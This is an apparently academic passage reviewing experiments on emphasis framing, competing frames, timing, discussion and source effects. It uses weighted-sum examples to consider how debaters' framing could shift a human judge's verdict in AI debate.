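The constants *i*₁ and *i*₂ only set the starting levels. The coefficient *a* is the article's effect on the importance rating, and *b* is how much support rises with that rating among readers of the same article. The total effect is *c*′ + *ab*, where *ab* is the part that runs through importance and *c*′ is the rest. A researcher concludes that part of the effect ran through importance after finding that the article changes the rating, that the rating predicts support, and that the article's own effect shrinks once the rating is in the equation.

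In Slothuus's data, the total effect was .19, and it fell to .11 once he included the ratings of importance and belief content. The ratings account for the difference of .08, or about two fifths of the effect. Part of that passes through beliefs about welfare recipients, so importance alone accounts for less. The poverty article also led readers to rate nobody being poor as more important, but this rating did not predict support for the bill.

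The method assumes that people settle on the rating before the verdict. Researchers can't test this assumption with the equations, because they can randomly assign stories but not ratings. Suppose the public order story convinces people that a fight is likely, and they decide to forbid the rally for that reason, without changing the weight they give to each value. When an experimenter then asks how important public order is, those who chose to forbid the rally rate it highly because they want to sound consistent. The story now predicts the rating, the rating predicts the verdict, and including the rating in the analysis shrinks the story's own effect. The results would suggest reweighting even though the weights hadn't changed.

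Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe what caused their judgments and instead offer a plausible explanation. In 1994, Wendy Rahn and colleagues studied whether the reasons voters give for liking a candidate produce the preference or rationalise it afterwards. Nelson and colleagues cite both works in their article on the Klan.

Slothuus asked students for ratings only after they had read the articles, because asking earlier might have revealed the experiment's purpose. He concedes that he therefore cannot show that importance or content changed. Random assignment partly makes up for this, since two groups that were alike beforehand should give similar ratings unless the articles made a difference. But it cannot show whether the ratings changed before or after the opinions did.

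An experimenter could test the order by asking half the participants for importance ratings before their verdict and half afterwards. If the stories changed the ratings only among people who had already given a verdict, those people would probably be rationalising. The comparison is imperfect because rating both speech and safety reminds people of both, which may weaken the frame.

Even honest ratings of importance can't be used directly as weights, because the weights in the weighted sum have to add up to 1 and a person can rate every consideration as very important. Suppose the judge in the rally example rates speech and safety at 6 out of 7, and we divide each rating by their total. Both get a weight of .5, and she refuses the permit with a score of −0.5. If a story lowers her rating of safety to 4, the weights become .6 and .4, and she permits the rally with a score of +0.2. If the story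 had lowered both ratings to 4, her verdict would not have changed, because it depends on the importance of one value relative to the other. Nobody knows whether people's ratings translate into weights as simply as this calculation assumes.

Ratings can also mix importance with belief. Slothuus measured belief content by asking how *important* each explanation was as a reason why people are on welfare. A student who gave "they don't do enough in order to find a job" a high rating may have believed it was true of most recipients, or only that this part of the truth deserved emphasis.

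Researchers can estimate weights from the verdicts instead of asking people how important each value is. They measure people's values and beliefs before the experiment and check how strongly each one predicts the verdict under each frame. Kinder and Sanders took a similar approach to affirmative action, looking at which considerations people's opposition drew on under each description. For the rally, an experimenter could ask each judge about many hypothetical marches that differ in how dangerous they are and in how much a ban would restrict speech. If the same increase in danger lowered her support for allowing a march more after the public order story than after the free speech story, safety would have gained weight, whatever she said about its importance.

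Reweighting also requires that the judge's value priorities stay the same. Slothuus measured students' commitment to economic equality in the first session, before they read the articles, but did not measure it again afterwards. A student who became more supportive of benefit cuts may therefore have reweighted the considerations in this case or come to care less about equality in general.

### Who responds to a single frame

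Slothuus expected the articles to affect people differently, so he used six factual questions to sort students by political awareness, meaning how closely they follow politics and how well they understand it. Among the most aware, the effect came from changes in importance alone, as pure reweighting would predict. Among the moderately aware, it came from changes in both importance and belief content. He found no significant effect among the least aware and suggests that they may not have taken in the frame.

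The subgroups are too small to support such precise contrasts. The difference between the two articles was .11 among the 49 least aware students, .31 among the 69 moderately aware ones and .16 among the 88 most aware ones. The .16 difference is statistically significant and the .11 difference is not, but they are only .05 apart. With so few students in the least aware group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of .11. It might also have missed a small change in the beliefs of the most aware students, which weakens the finding that importance alone moved them. The results make Slothuus's account plausible, and a larger experiment could test it properly.

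Slothuus also compared students with strong and weak commitments on equality. The articles made a difference of .20 among those with weak commitments and a statistically insignificant .10 among those with strong ones. But his strong group combined firm egalitarians with firm opponents of redistribution. Slothuus acknowledges that strong values might block only the frames that conflict with them. If so, the job article could have moved only one half of the group, and the group's average would not show this.

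An experiment by the political scientist David Rousseau supports that idea. Strong realists, who put national security and power first in foreign policy, were much more likely to support military intervention after seeing it framed as a matter of security. Neither strong realists nor strong idealists responded to frames that conflicted with their outlook. A debater arguing for the rally might therefore strengthen a civil libertarian's support for it and sway a judge who is torn between speech and safety, but fail to persuade someone firmly committed to public order. Rousseau also found that vivid video had more influence than newspaper text, as long as the pictures reinforced the frame in the soundtrack. Effects found with television stories may therefore be smaller in a written debate.

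### When the source matters

*On the Limits of Framing Effects*, a second article by Druckman (2001), examined whether a frame's influence depends on who presents it. Using material from the Klan experiments, he attributed the framing of a rally to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frames influenced readers when attributed to the *Times* but not when attributed to the *Enquirer*.

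This is difficult to explain if frames work by bringing words to mind, since the *Enquirer* can mention free speech just as often as the *Times*. Readers seem to have judged whether the emphasis deserved their attention. They may have trusted the *Times* because they accepted its view of which value mattered most. Or they may have changed their belief about how likely violence was, reasoning that a serious newspaper would not dwell on violence unless it was likely.

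The distinction matters for AI debate because the judge usually knows that the debaters are advocates. A debater assigned to oppose the rally will talk about danger whether or not there is any, and a judge who understands this should learn nothing from the emphasis. Framing effects that depend on trust in the source should therefore be smaller in a debate. Effects that come from a change in how the judge weighs values could persist, since a judge can distrust an advocate and still come to think that safety matters more than she had assumed.

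Later work on sources has less clear results. Levine and Stephenson showed statements on cutting government programmes and on stem-cell research to students at two Canadian universities and one American university. On government programmes, the frame and the source both affected the American students' opinions, but only the source affected the Canadians'. The source also changed how important the Canadians rated several beliefs, while the frame alone did not. Because importance ratings can change for reasons other than emphasis, they are a less reliable sign of reweighting. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, suggest that a frame's influence may also depend on whether its source and audience share an identity.

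### Separating emphasis from information

In a working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information, Not Emphasis, Changes Opinions*, Thomas Leeper and Slothuus argue that framing experiments have mixed emphasis with information, and that the information causes the changes in opinion usually credited to emphasis. If they are right, a debater who only repeats what the judge already knows should have little effect on her verdict.

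Many of the single-frame results fit this argument. Respondents who hear "Given the risk of violence" are also told that there is a risk. The Klan stories could have given viewers different impressions of how dangerous the rally was, and the Danish articles quoted people who disagreed about whether the unemployed want to work. None of these experiments held information completely fixed while varying the emphasis.

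The survey question is the hardest result for Leeper and Slothuus to explain, because it produced a gap of 40 points with so little information. If information alone caused these effects, longer frames might be expected to have larger ones. The Danish articles were longer and moved opinion by only about a fifth of the scale, but the two results aren't comparable, because the survey measured the percentage of people who said yes and the Danish study measured an average on a seven-point scale. The issues also differed, and a survey respondent who has just heard about a rally is easier to sway than a student with views on welfare. The phrase about free speech is still the best candidate for emphasis without information, but it needs a comparison with the same question asked without an opening phrase.

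A better test would vary information and emphasis independently. Every judge would receive the same short description of the rally, and half would also learn a new fact, such as a police report of threats against the marchers. Within each half, some would read a version that opens with safety and returns to it several times, and the others would read one that gives speech and safety equal space. Researchers could then measure the effect of emphasis by comparing judges who have the same facts, and the effect of the new fact by comparing judges who read versions with the same emphasis.

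The experimenter would also have to ask the judges how likely they thought violence was, because repetition can raise this estimate without any new fact. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to arrange in an AI debate. The experimenter could give a debater a fixed list of facts, let the judge read the list before the debate, and instruct the debater to spend either one turn or all its turns on safety.

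## Experiments in which people hear opposing frames

A judge in an AI debate usually hears both sides' emphasis, because the opponent gets to reply. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault report that when people heard only one side, their answers about the hate group's rally differed by 40 points depending on the wording. They argue that people who hear both sides return to the one that fits their values. For example, a civil libertarian who hears only about the risk of violence may say the rally should not be allowed, then change her answer when someone reminds her of free speech, which she already values.

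If they are right, reweighting is mainly a problem with one-sided messages, and a debate would largely correct it. Each debater would remind the judge of what the other had left out, and she would decide according to her own priorities. But this assumes that the two reminders work equally well. If one side's frame is much more compelling than the other's, the judge may follow it whatever her values are.

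### Strong frames against weak ones

Chong and Druckman tested this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) by varying both how good the frames were and which sides people heard. They ran two experiments, the first with 869 participants on a proposal to manage urban growth, and the second with 1,277 participants on a hate group's right to hold a rally. Each experiment had 17 conditions with different combinations of frames, including one with no frames.

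They had established the strength of each frame in a pretest. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2012) describes how such pretests usually work. Researchers show several frames to people who will not take part in the main experiment and ask how effective or applicable each one is. A frame counts as stronger than another if its ratings are significantly higher. For example, most people would probably find public safety a stronger argument against a rally than litter in the streets.

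The table shows support for allowing the rally, where 1 is full support. The last column shows the calculated support if each frame had kept the effect it had alone.

| Frames received | Support | If separate effects added up |
|---|---|---|
| None | .41 | |
| Strong speech frame | .60 | |
| Strong safety frame | .26 | |
| Weak speech frame | .50 | |
| Weak speech frame and strong safety frame | .26 | .35 |

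By itself, the weak speech frame raised support by .09, about half as much as the strong speech frame. When people also heard the strong safety frame, support was as low as when they heard the safety frame alone. An experimenter who tested the weak frame only by itself would have greatly overestimated how useful it would be in a debate.

This fits Chong and Druckman's view that opposing frames make people evaluate what they hear more deliberately. A reader who sees the weak frame beside a rival has to judge which gives the better reason, and finds the weak one less convincing. Strong frames seem to beat weak ones even when people hear the weak frame several times, according to Druckman and colleagues' summary of this research.

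Two strong opposing frames tend to cancel each other out. If their effects on support for the rally added up, support would be .45, close to the .41 among people who received no frame. So an opponent can undo a debater's reweighting of the judge's values, but only with a frame of similar strength.

This result is hard to explain with Dietrich and List's model or with value-based argumentation, since neither allows one frame to appeal to a value more effectively than another. A defender of Dietrich and List could reply that the weak frame never made speech a motivating reason for people who had also read about safety. That would explain the result, but it requires evidence of what those people were thinking about.

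### A weak argument can help the other side

In the urban growth experiment, adding a weak frame against the proposal to a strong frame in favour increased support for the proposal. Support was .57 among people who received no frame, .70 among those who received only the strong frame, and .80 among those who received both.

One explanation is that people take a weak argument as a sign that the speaker has no stronger one. Suppose a judge hears a good speech about freedom of expression, and the reply is that the marchers will leave litter. She may reason that the opponent would have mentioned a serious danger if there were one, and so change her belief about the facts. This inference is more reasonable in AI debate than in a newspaper, because a capable debater trying to win has a strong incentive to use its best argument. The inference would still mislead her if the debater had misjudged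 what she would find convincing.

The weighted sum provides another explanation. Suppose a judge gives speech a weight of .6 and an evaluation of +3, and safety a weight of .4 and an evaluation of −4, so her score for the rally is +0.2. The rally's opponent then brings up litter, which the judge rates at −0.5. If litter takes a weight of .2, all of it from safety, the score becomes (.6 × 3) + (.2 × −4) + (.2 × −0.5) = +0.9. The judge now supports the rally more strongly because the minor objection about litter took weight from the serious one about safety. The point about the cafés hurt the permit's own advocate in the same way.

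An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking the judge how likely violence is. Her estimate should fall if she has inferred that the rally is safe, and stay the same if litter has merely displaced safety in her thinking. The opponent would need evidence of danger in the first case, but may only need to bring up safety again in the second.

It isn't clear how often weak frames backfire. In the rally experiment, adding the weak speech frame to the strong safety frame left support exactly where the strong frame alone had put it, so the weak frame didn't backfire. The 17 conditions also made the groups small, averaging about 51 people in the smaller experiment and 75 in the larger one, so a difference of .10 between two groups is not very precise. There is better evidence that a weak frame loses its effect against a strong one than that it helps the other side.

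### Back to one's values, or towards the middle

Chong and Druckman disagree with Sniderman and Theriault about what happens to people with firm values. When Chong and Druckman sorted participants by their values, they found that strong frames on both sides pulled people towards the middle. They argue that hearing both sides doesn't simply return people to the position their values favour, because a compelling frame from the other side still affects them.

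One judge, a civil libertarian, might rate speech at +4 and safety at −2 and give them weights of .7 and .3. Before the debate, her weighted sum is (.7 × 4) + (.3 × −2) = +2.2. A second judge, who cares most about order, rates speech at +2 and safety at −4, with weights of .3 and .7, so his sum is −2.2. If Sniderman and Theriault are right, a balanced debate should leave both judges near these scores. If Chong and Druckman are right, it might move both judges' weights to .5 and .5, which would change her score to +1 and his to −1.

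The two judges' scores average zero both before and after the debate. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the frames had cancelled out, even though both judges had changed how much weight they gave each value. Every finding that equal frames cancel, including those from later experiments, therefore calls for caution. It shows that neither side gained overall, but individual people may still have reweighted the values substantially in opposite directions.

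Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. Suppose the civil libertarian hears only the safety frame, and her weights change to .3 and .7. Her score falls to −0.2, and she refuses the permit. A score of +1 after hearing both sides looks like a return to her values when compared with −0.2, but like a retreat from them when compared with the +2.2 she started from. Both descriptions are accurate, so someone who wants to know whether debate protects a judge's weights needs to measure them before she hears either side.

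Both judges keep their verdicts in this example, but the civil libertarian is now easier to sway. She would refuse the permit if the weight she gives speech fell below a third, and the debate has already lowered that weight from .7 to .5.

The disagreement is sharper when one frame is stronger than the other. Sniderman and Theriault's account suggests that a civil libertarian needs only a reminder of free speech to hold firm, which even a weak frame can provide. In Chong and Druckman's experiment, however, the weak speech frame did not raise average support when the safety frame was strong. Some committed civil libertarians may still have held firm, because an average can hide such individuals.

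### What neither side mentions

Opposing frames can also change a verdict by narrowing what people think about. In *Values, Framing, and Citizens' Thoughts about Policy Issues* (2005), Paul Brewer and Kimberly Gross studied how value frames affect people's thoughts about school vouchers, which are public funds that parents can spend on private schooling. Frames that appealed to a value led people to think about vouchers in terms of that value and to have fewer thoughts about them overall. A value frame can therefore give people a common way to discuss a question while making other considerations less likely to occur to them.

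An opponent who discusses the same values doesn't correct this. Suppose the judge in the rally case cares about speech (+3), safety (−4) and treating all applicants alike (+4), with weights of .3, .3 and .4. Her score is +1.3, so she would permit the rally. The debaters then argue about speech and safety with equal skill, until the weights of both values rise to .45 and the weight of equal treatment falls to .1. The score is now (.45 × 3) + (.45 × −4) + (.1 × 4) = −0.05, so she would refuse the rally, even though speech and safety still have equal weight.

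The debater for the permit should have raised equal treatment, and a skilled one might have done so. But Druckman and colleagues cite content analyses which found that competing sides in policy disputes tend to use very few frames. A debater with few turns also has an incentive to keep to a few frames, especially if a weaker point might distract the judge from a stronger one.

Some considerations help neither debater. If one has to argue for permitting the march and the other for refusing it, neither gains by pointing out that the group could meet in a park on the edge of town. A judge who would have thought of this compromise on her own may be less likely to think of it after a vigorous debate about speech and safety. The original proposal for AI debate lets debaters choose their own answers, so one of them could argue for the park, but experiments that assign two fixed answers rule this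 out.

### The same pattern on other issues

Druckman also tested strong frames against weak ones in a 2010 study of opinion on a publicly funded casino. In the pretest, people rated the casino's economic benefits and social costs as strong considerations, and its entertainment value and moral implications as weak ones. When other participants received mixtures of these frames, only the strong ones affected opinion. Druckman and colleagues report that a single exposure to the economic frame moved opinion by 41%, even against several frames about morality.

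Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus then tested two national issues in an internet survey in the spring of 2011. The issues were offshore drilling for oil and gas in the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf of Mexico, and the DREAM Act, a bill to let some immigrants who had come to the United States illegally as children become citizens. The survey company drew the sample to resemble the American population, and the analysis covers 646 people who identified with or leaned towards one of the two main parties.

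To choose the frames, the researchers collected seven prominent arguments on each issue and asked 138 other people to rate them. They kept four per issue, one strong and one weak on each side. The strong argument for drilling was that it would lower petrol prices and create jobs, and the weak one was that it would lead to new technology. Except for a control group, everyone received one argument for each policy and one against it. Some conditions also included information about the parties, but the basic comparison uses only the conditions without it.

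When people heard strong arguments both for and against drilling, support moved by slightly more than 2% among Democrats and about 5% among Republicans compared with the control group, and neither shift was statistically significant. When the argument for drilling was strong and the one against it was weak, support rose by nearly 19% among Democrats and 14% among Republicans. On the DREAM Act, the corresponding increases were nearly 15% and just over 17%. Opinion moved significantly towards the stronger argument in all eight comparisons between unequal frames (two issues, two parties, and either side having the stronger argument). It did not move significantly in either direction when the frames were equal in strength.

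This is a useful replication of Chong and Druckman's result, with different issues and a broader sample, although Druckman helped to run all three studies. The evidence that strong frames beat weak ones is more secure than the evidence that equally strong frames cancel out. The 646 people were split among 13 conditions, so each condition had roughly 25 members of each party. If their answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a difference between two groups of that size would be about 0.4 points, or 7% of the scale. The study could easily miss a true shift of 10%. In fact, among Democrats, the weak argument for the DREAM Act came close to beating the weak argument against it.

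The experiment cannot show whether weak frames backfire, because no group received the strong argument alone. Everyone outside the control group received an argument from each side. The researchers chose issues on which they expected people to be somewhat conflicted, so that opinions would have room to change. Effects of this size are therefore less likely on a question that a judge has already settled. Participants received both arguments together and answered immediately, so the results don't show the effects of order or delay.

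### The average effect with and without an opponent

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing, with 64,083 participants, in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for averaging the results of many studies. They express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation of attitudes within the groups:

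*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare studies that used different scales. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Framing had an average effect on attitudes of 0.41. In experiments where people also received a competing frame, the average was 0.18.

In a large panel of judges whose attitudes to the rally follow a bell curve, with exactly half in favour, a frame that shifts every judge's attitude by 0.41 standard deviations would raise the share in favour to about 66%. A shift of 0.18 would raise it to about 57%. Competition removes much of the first effect, but the second would still matter in a close debate. If nearly all the judges were already on one side, the same shift would change very few verdicts.

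The competitive average probably combines quite different situations. For example, the average would be 0.18 if half the experiments matched equally strong frames and found no effect, while the other half set a strong frame against a weak one and found an effect of 0.36. A debater should then expect to gain nothing against an equally compelling opponent, but almost as much with a much stronger frame as it would unopposed. The average alone therefore can't predict the outcome of a particular debate.

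There are other reasons not to treat 0.18 as the amount of reweighting in a debate. The meta-analysis covers different types of framing effects, so the figure isn't an estimate for emphasis framing alone. Experiments with competing frames may also differ from those without them in their issues, participants or wording. Chong and Druckman avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to hear one side or both within the same experiment.

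Amsalem and Zoizner also found that framing has a medium-sized effect on emotions but a negligible one on behaviour. They take the results as evidence that citizens are more competent than some scholars have supposed. How much framing sways the judge of an AI debate probably depends on whether the verdict is more like an attitude or an action. A paid participant who ticks a box about an imaginary rally is reporting an attitude, but an official who decides whether a real march can go ahead has to answer for the decision, and a frame may move her less.

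### What makes a frame strong

Researchers call a frame strong when people in a pretest rate it as effective. The finding that strong frames win therefore shows that these ratings are consistent from one group to another, and that experimenters can use them to predict which side will win. It doesn't explain why one frame is more compelling or establish that the more compelling frame is the better reason. Druckman and colleagues likewise don't assume that strong frames lead to more desirable opinions, because the ratings record what people perceive.

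Their own drilling arguments illustrate the problem. The strong argument against drilling was that workers have to learn new skills to protect themselves from its dangers, and that marine life has to adapt to it. The weak one was that the agencies that regulate drilling had recently reported being overwhelmed. A year before the survey, the Deepwater Horizon accident had caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. Someone who knew the industry might well consider overwhelmed regulators the more serious objection, because training can protect workers, but overwhelmed agencies may not carry out inspections. Among the respondents, though, only the argument about workers and marine life could compete with the promise of cheaper petrol.

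In other cases, the ratings seem to track quality fairly well. The weak argument for the DREAM Act was that many people supported it, which is a poor reason to think it a good law. The strong one described what the young immigrants could go on to do, such as becoming doctors or teachers. If competition only eliminated arguments like the first, it would improve the judge's verdict. The casino study is harder to assess because its participants found moral objections weak, but a moral objection is the most important one to someone who believes that a government should not profit from gambling. A frame that the average person finds unconvincing may still express something a particular judge cares about deeply.

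Strong frames may also win because they contain more information. The argument that drilling will lower petrol prices and create jobs consists of two factual claims about matters that affect most people's lives. Its weak counterpart, about new technology, gives them less reason to think that they will benefit. A respondent who preferred the first argument may have learned something about the consequences of drilling without changing the weight she gives to each value. Experiments with opposing frames therefore make it even harder to separate emphasis from information, because the two sides may differ in how much information they provide as well as in what they stress.

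All this limits what AI debate can achieve by pitting equally capable debaters against each other, because they may have unequal material. It is easier to make a judge care about a bystander with a broken arm than about a slow decline in people's willingness to speak. If a debater lies about the bystander, its opponent can expose the lie. If the story is true, the opponent can say that such injuries are rare, or look for an equally compelling case of someone a city has silenced. Such a case may not exist, even if the judge would, on reflection, give speech more weight.

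### When the judge belongs to a side

A frame's strength can also change when people think about which group they belong to. In the other conditions of the drilling experiment, Druckman and colleagues kept the arguments the same but told participants that Republicans in Congress tended to support drilling and Democrats tended to oppose it. Some participants also read that the parties were not far apart and that each had members on both sides. Others read that "the partisan divide is stark" and that most members of each party agreed with the rest of their party.

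When the parties seemed close, people still followed the stronger argument. Democrats who received a strong argument for drilling and a weak one against it became 15% more supportive, even though the strong argument came with a Republican endorsement. Republicans who received a strong argument against drilling and a weak one for it became nearly 11% less supportive. The researchers suggest that people consider the arguments first and turn to their party only when the arguments are equally good. Republicans fit the second part of this explanation better than Democrats. When the arguments were equally good, Republicans moved significantly towards their party's position in three cases out of four, and Democrats in only one.

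When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even when its argument was weak. Democrats who read the same strong argument for drilling and weak argument against it became nearly 13% less supportive of drilling, a 28-point difference from Democrats who had read that the parties were close. On both issues, people also rated their own party's argument as more effective, although members of the two parties had agreed in the pretest on how strong the arguments were.

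This comparison may be closer to pure reweighting than the contest between arguments. Both groups of Democrats received the same claims about drilling and knew which party was on which side. The texts differed only in how they described the division between the parties. People who read about a stark divide later rated their party identity as more important to them, which suggests that the description gave loyalty more weight. The researchers attribute another possible explanation to the political scientist Gabriel Lenz. A united party may seem more certain of its position, and its supporters may change their beliefs about the policy because they take that certainty as evidence.

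The effectiveness ratings are open to the same doubt as the importance ratings in the single-frame experiments, because participants gave their opinions and rated the arguments in the same survey. The researchers therefore chose not to test whether the ratings explained the opinions.

AI debaters don't normally have a party's endorsement, but a debater could produce a similar effect by describing the rally as a battle between two political camps. It could do this without a better argument about speech or safety, and without saying anything false about the rally. The opponent could reply that people within each camp disagree about such permits, much like the text that kept people's attention on the arguments. This reply would work only if it were true and the judge had not already decided which camp was hers.

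Druckman and colleagues found that people who read about a stark divide relied less on the arguments but became more confident in their opinions. Asking the judge how sure she is would therefore not reveal that she had relied less on the arguments.

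## Opposing frames over time, in discussion and in real disputes

In the experiments on competition between frames, people read both sides within minutes and gave their opinions immediately, and equally strong frames tended to cancel out. Outside the laboratory, people rarely encounter both sides together. A resident may read about the danger of the rally on Monday and about free speech the following week, talk to a neighbour in between, and skip any article whose headline annoys her. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out that policy debates and campaigns take place over time, while most framing research looks at a single moment. In an AI debate, too, one debater speaks first and one speaks last, and the judge may give her verdict a minute or a week later.

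### When the other side comes days later

In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) ran two experiments in which people received opposing frames either together or in sessions days or weeks apart. One experiment concerned the USA Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the American government's powers to investigate suspected terrorists. Frames for the Act stressed the threat of terrorism, and frames against it stressed civil liberties. When people received both sides at once, the frames cancelled each other out, as in earlier work. When time passed between them, most people leaned towards whichever frame they had received last, because the effect of the first had faded.

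A minority held to the first frame instead. Chong and Druckman explain this by how people form opinions. Someone who processes messages *online*, in the psychologist's sense, updates her overall opinion as each message arrives, and she keeps that opinion though she may later forget the reasons for it. Someone whose judgment is *memory-based* forms an opinion only when asked, from whatever she can recall, which is mostly what she heard last. In the Patriot Act experiment, the researchers encouraged online processing by asking some participants how far each statement raised or lowered their support for the Act. They gave others a task that drew attention to the wording instead.

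The weighted sum shows how much timing could matter. In this example, which uses invented figures, the judge who rates speech at +3 and safety at −4 starts with equal weights. Each side's argument moves .2 of the weight towards its own value, and half of any shift is left after a week.

| Order of the arguments | Weight on speech | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day, verdict at once | .50 | −0.5 | Refuse |
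| Free speech first, safety a week later, verdict at once | .40 | −1.2 | Refuse |
| Safety first, free speech a week later, verdict at once | .60 | +0.2 | Permit |
| Safety first, free speech a week later, verdict after another week | .55 | −0.15 | Refuse |

The judge hears the same two arguments every time, but she permits the rally only if the argument for free speech comes last and she decides soon after hearing it.

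A judge who makes up her mind as she listens could show the reverse pattern. If she keeps all of the first shift and the reply moves her only half as far, she permits the rally when she hears about free speech first (.5 + .2 − .1 = .6) and refuses when she hears about safety first (.4). On a panel split equally between the two kinds of judge, the average weight on speech would be .5 in either order, even though the order decided every judge's verdict.

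If the civil liberties frame had changed how people rank liberty and security in general, its effect should have lasted longer than a few days or weeks. The fading fits better with a temporary change in the weight people gave to these values. But people also forget facts, so the effect would have faded in the same way if the first message had given them a belief that they later forgot.

### What a late reply has to overcome

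A *counterframe* responds to a frame people have already received. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, Chong and Druckman used a multi-session experiment to study how the timing and repetition of counterframes affect their success. They found that the best strategy depends on the audience. People motivated to form strong opinions in response to the first frame tend to defend those opinions when they receive the counterframe.

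A late reply, then, has to overcome the strength of the opinion the listener has already formed, which depends partly on temperament. Psychologists measure a trait called the *need to evaluate* by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I form opinions about everything." High scorers have usually reached a view before the second speaker begins, but low scorers usually haven't, and the first frame may have faded so far for them that the reply meets little resistance.

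An opponent's best timing therefore depends on the listener. With the first kind, it should reply at once, before her opinion firms up. With the second kind, it does better to wait until shortly before the decision, because the effect of its own frame will fade too. An opponent that doesn't know which kind of listener it faces could reply early and again at the end, if the format allows it.

Judges also keep their first opinions for different reasons. One may have thought hard about the rally and found that the argument for free speech still holds despite the objection about safety. Another may dislike changing her mind. Both would look equally stable in an experiment that records only their opinions.

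### Talking it over

People also hear opposing frames from each other. In *Framing and Deliberation*, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) studied how conversation changes the effect of a frame that people have already read. Some participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform, meaning limits on donations to political campaigns, as a threat to free speech. Others read one that presented it as a check on special interests. Participants then either gave their opinions without talking to anyone or first discussed the issue in small groups. In some groups everyone had read the same article, and in others members had read different ones.

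Discussion eliminated the framing effect when people had read different articles, but made no difference when they had all read the same one. Four people who had all just read about special interests could have reminded each other that donations are also a form of expression, since most adults have heard that argument before, but the conversations did not have that effect.

The second result resembles the cancelling of equally strong frames, and it has more than one possible explanation. Members of the mixed groups may have weighed the two values more carefully after hearing a real person defend each. They may also have moved towards one another out of politeness. If average support starts at .6 among readers of one article and .4 among readers of the other, and everybody in each mixed group drifts to the group's average, both sets of readers end at .5 and the framing effect disappears, even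 if nobody thought harder about the values. The members also shared information from their articles, so the conversation could have changed their beliefs as well as the weights they gave the values.

Druckman and Nelson asked for opinions again some days later, and their results suggest that framing effects may be short-lived even when nobody has argued against them. Chong and Druckman later studied this fading in more detail.

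A panel of judges who confer before the verdict would differ from these groups in that they would all have heard the same debate. If one debater's emphasis had swayed them all in the same direction, they would resemble the groups in which everyone had read the same article, and conferring would probably not correct the effect. Judges could learn more from one another if they had heard the debate in different orders, or if each had heard a different pair of debaters.

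### Choosing what to read

Participants in most framing experiments read whatever the researcher gives them. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman and colleagues let some participants choose what to read. Their experiment on health care policy ran over several sessions. Participants read one frame early and an opposing frame later. In between, some received the early frame again, some received nothing on the subject, and some picked their own articles.

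People who chose their own reading kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected the later one, reversing the usual finding that the latest frame prevails. Their opinions were about as stable as those of people to whom the researchers had shown the first frame repeatedly. The likely reason is that they chose articles that agreed with the view they had just formed, and so repeated the first frame to themselves.

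The judge of an AI debate is less free than a newspaper reader to choose what she hears, because both debaters speak whether or not she wants to hear them. But some designs let her choose which debater to question, which piece of evidence to open or which part of a long transcript to reread, and she may use that choice to reinforce the first debater's emphasis. Requiring her to open one item from each side in turn would make this harder.

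People have also often seen messages about an issue before they take part in an experiment. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, Druckman and Leeper (2012) call the effect of these earlier messages *pretreatment*. A frame that participants saw on the evening news a month ago may have already changed their opinions, and left those opinions strong enough that seeing the frame again has no effect. An experimenter who then shows them the frame and finds no change may wrongly conclude that it is ineffective. Comparing them with the control group doesn't reveal the problem, because the control group has watched the same news.

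Pretreatment makes it harder to tell who is vulnerable to reweighting. Most Americans have already heard the case for letting hateful groups speak and the case for keeping them off the streets. A frame that still moves them might move them further on a question that is new to them, such as whether a hospital may use a dead patient's recordings to comfort a relative. Experiments on well-known disputes could therefore underestimate a debater's influence on a new one. They could also overestimate it, if a familiar phrase works by reminding people of arguments they already know and they know none about the new question.

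### How litigants frame a case

Lawyers have long experience choosing which consideration a judge should see first. In *Supreme Court Litigants and Strategic Framing*, Justin Wedeking (2010) examined the briefs in 110 prominent US Supreme Court cases from the 1979 to 1989 terms to find out whether parties choose their frames strategically and whether the choice affects their chances of winning.

Wedeking drew his hypotheses partly from the political scientist William Riker, who argued that politicians often win by changing which dimension of a dispute people attend to, and seldom by changing minds on a given dimension. Riker also proposed that when one side has the better of a theme, the other side drops it, and that when neither does, both drop it. After a lower court rules, the losing party has an obvious motive to describe the case in a new way, and the winning party to keep the old description.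 Wedeking concludes that the evidence supports the view that parties frame their cases strategically.

This is good evidence that experienced advocates choose their emphasis carefully, even before expert judges. They would be unlikely to do so if they thought that justices saw through every frame. It is weaker evidence that emphasis changes verdicts, because nobody assigned the frames at random.

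A made-up example shows how misleading the figures could be. Out of 100 cases, 60 are strong on the law and 40 are weak. Strong cases win 80% of the time and weak ones 30%, whatever the brief emphasises. Lawyers stress free speech in 50 of the strong cases, where the precedents suit it, and in 10 of the weak ones. Briefs that stress free speech then win 43 times out of 60, or 72%, and the others win 17 times out of 40, or about 43%. The gap is 29 points, even though the frame has no effect on who wins.

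The error can also be in the opposite direction. A lawyer with a hopeless case may try an unusual frame because the ordinary one is sure to fail, and her defeats will make unusual frames look useless. Researchers can adjust for some differences between cases, such as the justices' known leanings or the parties' resources, but not for what only the lawyers knew about the strength of a case when they chose the frame.

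Case selection could also explain a link between new frames and winning. The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases and reverses the lower court more often than it affirms, so petitioners, the parties that ask the Court to take a case, win more than half the time. If petitioners also tend to introduce new frames, those frames will be correlated with winning even if they don't affect the outcome.

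### Innocence and the death penalty

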